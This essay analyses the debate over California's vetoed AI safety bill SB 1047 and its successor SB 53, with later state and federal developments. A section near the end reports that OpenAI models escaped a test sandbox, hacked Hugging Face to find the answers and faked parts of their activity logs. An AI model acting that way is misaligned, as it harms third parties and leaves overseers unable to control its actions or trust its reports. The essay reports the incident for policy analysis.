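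SB 1047 would not have removed these obstacles for private plaintiffs, who could not sue under the bill itself but kept their rights under other laws. It would have produced better evidence, because developers would have had to write down their precautions and keep their test results. As Andreessen Horowitz said, the bill created new civil liability, since its penalties and its audit and reporting duties went beyond tort law. But the basic duty to avoid careless harm already existed, as Calvin said, so a company that released a dangerous open model faced possible lawsuits with or without SB 1047. The bill's main contribution would have been to make developers take precautions before a catastrophe, since even a successful lawsuit afterwards might bankrupt the company without compensating most of the victims.

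### What liability costs if nothing goes wrong

Calvin compared compliance to fire insurance, assuming that even a few percent risk of disaster justifies some spending. He estimated that compliance would cost about $1.4 million to $12.5 million for the training run in the previous section. If the only harm at stake were a $500 million cyberattack, a developer spending $12.5 million would break even by lowering the chance of the attack by 2.5 percentage points, and one spending $1.4 million would break even at about 0.3 points. The insurance argument is therefore fairly weak for the smallest critical harms if compliance is expensive, and much stronger for a pandemic that could kill millions.

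Besides the cost of compliance, Rodriguez mentioned harm to incentives, which the comparison with insurance does not cover. A homeowner who buys fire insurance still lives in the house, but a developer worried about liability may decide not to release a model at all. The developer must decide before anyone knows whether the danger is real, and much of the loss falls on the startups and researchers who would have used the model.

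### Llama 7 and the case for open weights

Calvin used a hypothetical future model, "Llama 7", to explain why he thought developers of open models should share responsibility. In his example, Meta tests the model and finds that it can easily attack critical infrastructure through undiscovered software flaws. Meta trains it to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. Someone then removes the safeguard very cheaply and causes a catastrophe. Calvin did not think Meta could disclaim all responsibility for misuse it could so easily have foreseen.

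The example is persuasive partly because Meta knows about the danger. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the company Answer.AI, considered a more ordinary case in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). He compared a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, whose makers cannot ensure that nobody will misuse it. He argued that if the law held makers liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make such tools. He wanted the state to regulate risky uses instead, and he thought restricting open models would make AI less safe because fewer outside experts could examine it.

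Howard wrote in April, when the bill was broader. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed that month had no cost threshold and also covered models that performed as well as those trained with 10^26 operations. Later amendments addressed much of his concern about small developers, but not his objection to holding the maker of a general-purpose tool responsible for what others do with it.

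Fei-Fei Li shared that objection. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) wrote that no developer could predict every possible use of a model and that the bill would make developers "pull back and act defensively". She also feared for universities, whose students and researchers depend on open models. The bill would have given researchers a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but only if the legislature later funded it. Yann LeCun said more generally that "the future has to be open source," according to Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*.

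Rodriguez asked Calvin about a popular analogy that compared the bill to suing an engine manufacturer because a driver had hit someone. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made nearly the same argument in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. He wrote that if motor makers were liable whenever anyone used a motor harmfully, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and the world would lose blenders and dialysis machines along with guided bombs.

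Ng was describing liability for every harmful use, which the bill did not impose. Calvin replied that an engine maker can be liable if its engine explodes when someone misuses it and a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the explosion. Calvin's example is closer to how negligence works, but it is hard to say what a reasonable alternative design would be for an open model. Developers had no reliable way to stop people who had the weights from removing a model's safeguards. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* concluded that Meta might be able to comply only by not releasing the weights.

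Some supporters accepted this. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped such releases, it would be a sign that somebody should have stopped them. Dean Ball, a policy writer and critic of the bill, wished more supporters would admit this. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he argued that even after the August changes, liability would make open models at the future frontier "challenging, if not impossible."

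Calvin said that the bill treated open and closed developers alike, and its main duties did apply to both, but he acknowledged that developers of open models might find those duties harder to meet. He pointed out that users can get around the safeguards of closed models too. However, a closed developer can watch for misuse, fix a weakness or cut off a customer. Meta could do none of this for copies of Llama 7 on other people's computers. The bill might therefore have kept Meta from publishing the weights of a model with a dangerous ability, while a competitor could still have sold supervised access to a similar model.

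Lawrence Lessig, who founded Creative Commons and has long campaigned for free software, thought this difference justified stricter treatment. "You basically have a bomb that you're making available for free," he told Transformer, adding that there was no sure way to defuse it. He rejected the comparison with earlier software, which many people think openness made safer. He said nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. Lessig wrote in The Economist that "at some point" the risk of misuse clearly becomes too great, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the essay, *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024).

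His position was less absolute than the bomb comparison suggests. He thought existing models were unlikely to pose a significant risk and that people in poorer countries would get access to AI only through open projects. Better technical safeguards, such as ones users could not remove, might have eased his concern. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the open-source cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also backed the bill, according to The Shib Daily's *Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin Champion California’s AI Safety Bill* (2024).

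Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told Fortune that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with the company's earlier positions. But he thought the drafters had misunderstood who makes open models, since public and philanthropic organisations might train them too. The bill defined a developer as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation, so a charity that trained a covered model would have had the same duties as Meta, but a government laboratory apparently would not.

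Calvin's best reply to the wider fear was that the bill didn't affect most open-source work. He said that Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model, had probably cost well under $100 million to train, and that people could keep modifying it forever. As training became cheaper, the best open model below the threshold would keep improving. This is a good answer for startups that need a capable model, but not for people who want open models to match the best closed ones.

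### Li and the kill switch

Li's most specific claim was that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold, which would make programmers fear that the models they built on might disappear. Calvin disagreed, as did Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry. Marcus wrote in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the bill, the requirement did not apply once an open model had left the developer's control.

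The wording had been less clear when Li wrote on 6 August. The June text, printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The last phrase applied only to derivatives. On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz argued that developers therefore had to be able to shut down every covered model, even those they did not control.

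That reading of the untidy June text was possible but strained. The text counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy on someone else's computer was covered only if the developer controlled it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also explained that developers could build the shutdown into the hardware that ran a model rather than into the model, and that the open-source community could "rest easy". The final text added "controlled by a developer" to the rule for covered models too, so Li's claim was wrong about the bill that reached the governor.

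Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, still saw a burden on developers of open models after the changes. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he said that they could not track what others did to the code or ensure that an off switch worked. The final text resolved the problem with the switch, but tracking remained a problem. Developers had to take reasonable care that people could trace the actions of modified versions back to them, though only "to the extent reasonably possible".

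### Who answered for cheap modifications?

Rodriguez said in summarizing the bill that if someone spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, "the original developer holds responsibility". The gap in the final definition of a derivative, described in the previous section, makes this less certain. Read literally, the definition excluded a copy of Llama 7 that someone had fine-tuned for $1,000 to remove its safeguards. A copy whose safeguards were disabled without fine-tuning would have been a derivative regardless of cost.

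The gap probably dates from August. The June text had no minimum cost for fine-tuned derivatives. When Wiener added the $10 million threshold to protect people who fine-tune open models, the same figure appeared in the definition of derivatives.

Even on the literal reading, Meta might still have been liable. Critical harms included any that the original covered model had "materially enabled", and Llama 7 would have supplied almost all of the ability the attacker used. Calvin's August note supports this interpretation. He wrote that the original developer would be responsible only if its model had materially helped the attacker, and not if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Meta's testing duties would also have covered cheap modifications.

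Rodriguez was right that a person who spent $1,000 on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer under the bill, but she made the original developer's responsibility sound automatic. Meta would have been liable only if it had broken one of its own duties, for example by failing to take reasonable care. Wiener, by contrast, said that developers were not responsible if someone changed an open model into what was effectively a different one, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). A $1,000 change would have fallen far below the bill's threshold for when fine-tuning created a new covered model. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court had to decide whether removing a safeguard was enough to make Llama 7 a different model.

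## How a California law could set rules for the whole country

Calvin thought SB 1047 would matter far beyond California because the state's market is so large. A state can regulate the products that companies sell there, wherever they have their offices. A company that dislikes a rule can stop selling in the state, but Calvin told 80,000 Hours that it would have to weigh the share of revenue it would lose against the share it would spend on compliance. A company that stays usually wants to offer the same product everywhere, so people in other states get the Californian version too. Rodriguez compared this to the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to follow European Union rules worldwide.

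Calvin's estimate of compliance costs comes to between $1.4 million and $12.5 million for a $139 million training run. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year in the United States and its sales are proportional to population. California has about 39 million of the country's 340 million people, so it would account for about $57 million, and leaving would cost the developer much more than complying. Montana would account for about $1.6 million. At the higher estimate, the developer would do better to leave Montana, and complying would be worth the cost only in the dozen or so most populous states. This comparison somewhat overstates the states' power, because a company that leaves a market also saves the cost of serving it.

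The last step of the argument is especially strong for safety testing, because one set of tests covers every copy of a model, while a separate model for California would require the developer to pay for a second training run. That step is weaker for features that a company can easily switch off by region.

### Proposition 12

Calvin's example was Proposition 12, which 63% of California's voters approved in 2018. It bans the sale of whole pork from breeding pigs "confined in a cruel manner", including pigs raised in other states. Two groups of out-of-state producers sued, and the case ended with the U.S. Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The producers relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly restricting interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law.

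The Court ruled against them 5–4, but all nine justices agreed on the point that matters most for Calvin's argument, that there is no automatic ban on state laws that treat local and outside businesses alike but have large effects elsewhere. They split over whether the producers could still argue that the law's burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed its benefits to California. According to the Federalist Society, Chief Justice Roberts thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden and wanted to send the case back to the lower court. Justice Barrett also saw a substantial burden but voted with the majority because she did not think judges could weigh it against a moral benefit.

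Calvin called the Supreme Court's ruling on Proposition 12 "a close decision" and took it to mean that California could regulate products sold in the state, "including activities out of state". That last phrase goes a little too far, because Proposition 12 regulates sales in California, and out-of-state farmers who sell elsewhere can ignore it. Tidgren explained in *California's Proposition 12 Survives Supreme Court Challenge* that producers anywhere must meet the housing rules if they want to sell in California.

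SB 1047 would have been harder to defend than California's pork law in one respect, because several of the bill's duties began before training, when there was no model to sell. But the state would have had a stronger case if a court had weighed benefits against burdens, because preventing mass casualties benefits Californians more obviously than improving conditions for pigs in Iowa.

Calvin named several limits on a state's power. Companies may withdraw a product from a small state that demands too much, and a state's rules must be proportionate and must not protect local businesses from outside competition. Whistleblower rules in California's labour code apply only to people who work there, and a company's location can matter when a state sues before any harm has happened. He thought these limits changed a state's power by percentages, not orders of magnitude. The effect seems larger for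 whistleblower rules, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Its labour law reaches many of their employees directly, and a larger market would not give New York the same power.

### Would companies leave, and would China gain?

Opponents warned that SB 1047 would drive AI companies out of California. Calvin replied that the bill would still apply to companies that left, as long as they did business in the state. To escape it, Meta, for example, would have had to move its headquarters and give up its Californian customers. He admitted that companies had withheld some products from Europe because of regulation, but thought most of those cases concerned antitrust or data privacy. He also accepted that some level of regulation would make leaving worthwhile, but said this bill was "not really remotely close to that".

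This is a good answer to the threat of leaving the California market, but a company could still put its next office or new staff elsewhere. California would lose those jobs, and the company would still have to follow the law.

Calvin pointed out that some people who objected to the bill over competition with China also wanted to publish the weights of the most powerful models, which Chinese developers could then use. Those supporters of open weights were inconsistent, but this does not answer OpenAI, which kept its strongest models closed. Calvin also said that China regulates AI strictly, partly because the government worries about models undermining it. Those rules impose a different burden from testing for weapons risks, so they are little evidence of who would fall behind. His stronger argument was that leading American companies said they were already taking most of the precautions in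 the bill and were still ahead. He agreed that much heavier rules might require assurances from other countries.

Another problem is that a foreign developer that gives its model weights away and earns nothing in California has little reason to follow the state's law, because it has no revenue there to lose. Wiener told Mission Local in September 2026 that "countless" open models were already available to download and that many came from overseas.

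### Waiting for Congress

Members of Congress who opposed the bill, including Pelosi, wanted the federal government to set the rules. Calvin, who had worked in the US Senate for a year, said a federal law would be "much better" and noted that Congress could always replace SB 1047 with a national standard. But Congress had discussed a data privacy law for years without passing one, while California had enacted its own.

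Newsom did not reject this part of Calvin's case. In his veto message, he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on evidence.

Calvin also thought that President Biden's 2023 executive order was a poor substitute for a statute. It required companies to report on certain training runs and test results, but a later president could cancel it, and the Supreme Court had become wary of executive action that Congress had not specifically authorised. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, five months after the interview. Calvin was right about Congress too. In September 2026 Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two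 of the House members who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret it, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

### SB 53, the law that passed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. Wiener wrote those recommendations into a new bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Calvin worked on the bill as general counsel of Encode, one of its three sponsors.

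| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning |
| Developers with the main duties | Anyone who trained a covered model | Only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
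| Safety plan | Published with redactions; reasonable care required | Published with redactions; the developer must follow its own plan |
| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk remained | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and advisers who worked on risks | Only employees who work on the risks of critical safety incidents |
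| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Liability for harm | Damages in a suit by the Attorney General | No new liability |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Shutdown ability and customer checks by computing clusters | Required | Not required |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must explain how it approaches ten subjects, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, securing unreleased weights and managing risks from using its models internally. The law does not set a standard for judging those approaches. Before releasing a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, but it requires more public disclosure on this point, because SB 1047 did not require developers to publish test results.

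Some of the differences came from late amendments. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), these removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower rules. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the narrower protections. Most employees of an AI company do not work on critical safety incidents, so they must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but does not cover an engineer who reports something dangerous but legal.

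SB 53 ended up close to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and the whistleblower rules that exclude contractors.

SB 53 did less to answer Newsom's own objection. He vetoed SB 1047 for regulating only the largest and most expensive models, but SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test. The legislature conceded in the text of SB 53 that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and need another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

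Calvin's comparison between revenue and compliance costs explains why a company would stay in California under SB 53, but not why it would obey the law rather than pay the fine. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million under SB 53, about 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with just over $500 million in revenue. Under SB 1047, the maximum would have been $13.9 million for the $139 million training run.

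### OpenAI's subpoenas

In October 2025, shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home during dinner. According to Calvin, OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI was then in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics while they were working on SB 53. He refused to hand over the messages. OpenAI also subpoenaed several other nonprofits that had criticised it.

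Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case. Jason Kwon, who had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, replied that this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Subpoenas to outside parties are common in large lawsuits. The brief gave OpenAI a reason to ask about Encode's links to Musk, but it is a weaker reason for demanding messages with legislators about an AI safety bill. Calvin's account is better evidence of what OpenAI requested than of its motive.

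### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the original version would have required developers to write a safety protocol and let the state's attorney general see it unredacted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with SB 53.

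The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats long passages of California's law almost word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the list of subjects for a safety framework. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Some parts are stricter. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and pay for the new state office that oversees them, which can write further rules. The law has no audit requirement and no whistleblower section. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

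By October 2026 Illinois had a law of the same general kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California therefore influenced rules elsewhere, but mostly because other states copied its text. There is less evidence for the market effect Calvin described. SB 53 makes developers publish their frameworks online, where anyone in the country can read them, but according to the law's own findings, the major developers were already doing so voluntarily. New York gained a law with California's definitions but lost parts of a stronger bill, so the Californian compromise limited how strict New York's law was as well as setting a minimum.

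### Washington against the states

Congress considered blocking state AI laws twice in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. Later in the year, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, urged Congress to leave it out and argued that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". The final defence bill did not include preemption.

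Calvin had welcomed the idea of Congress replacing SB 1047 with a national standard. The moratorium would instead have stopped the states from regulating AI without putting any federal safety rules in place. SB 53 leaves room for the kind of federal action he wanted. It lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

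On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried another route, signing an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. The order also put some states' federal broadband funding at risk. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026).

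An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a federal rule based on one, so the president needed judges or legislators to override state laws. SB 53 was still in force in July 2026, when a serious incident tested it.

### The first test of SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities. They had found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Calvin called it the first major example of an AI escaping in a way that "actually harmed a third party".

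OpenAI did not have to report the attack to the state. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". Three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

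KQED read this exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, but the wording is less clear. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Later in August, after Snow had testified, outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. The state might still have concluded that the deception did not raise the risk of catastrophe enough, but the exclusion alone does not settle the matter.

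Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and the failure of a critical safety control. The state would still have had to show that the incident increased the risk of a critical harm and that the models were above its thresholds.

Calvin argued that SB 1047 would also have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The bill's yearly audits would have checked whether a company was following its safety plan, which is close to what METR and Redwood left out. But an audit might have come months after the attack.

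Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks while government bodies check their claims. The Hugging Face case exposed a weakness in those checks, because the state learned about the most important incident of the law's first year without any report under the law.

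Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. Critics had made the same accusation of regulatory capture against SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed.

### Audits return

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. These laws provide some of what SB 1047's audits would have needed, but a requirement to hire an auditor was still only a proposal in November.

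That proposal came from the Government Operations Agency, which SB 1047 would have put in charge of thresholds, guidance and audit rules. On 18 November 2026 the agency recommended that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. It also wanted the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and to limit the use of AI systems that design their own successors without human input. Newsom backed the recommendations. They go well beyond the bill he vetoed, which would have let companies choose their own tests and left any shutdown order to a judge.

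The legislature would have to turn most of this into law. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported in early December that Bonta and a state senator were introducing a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development.
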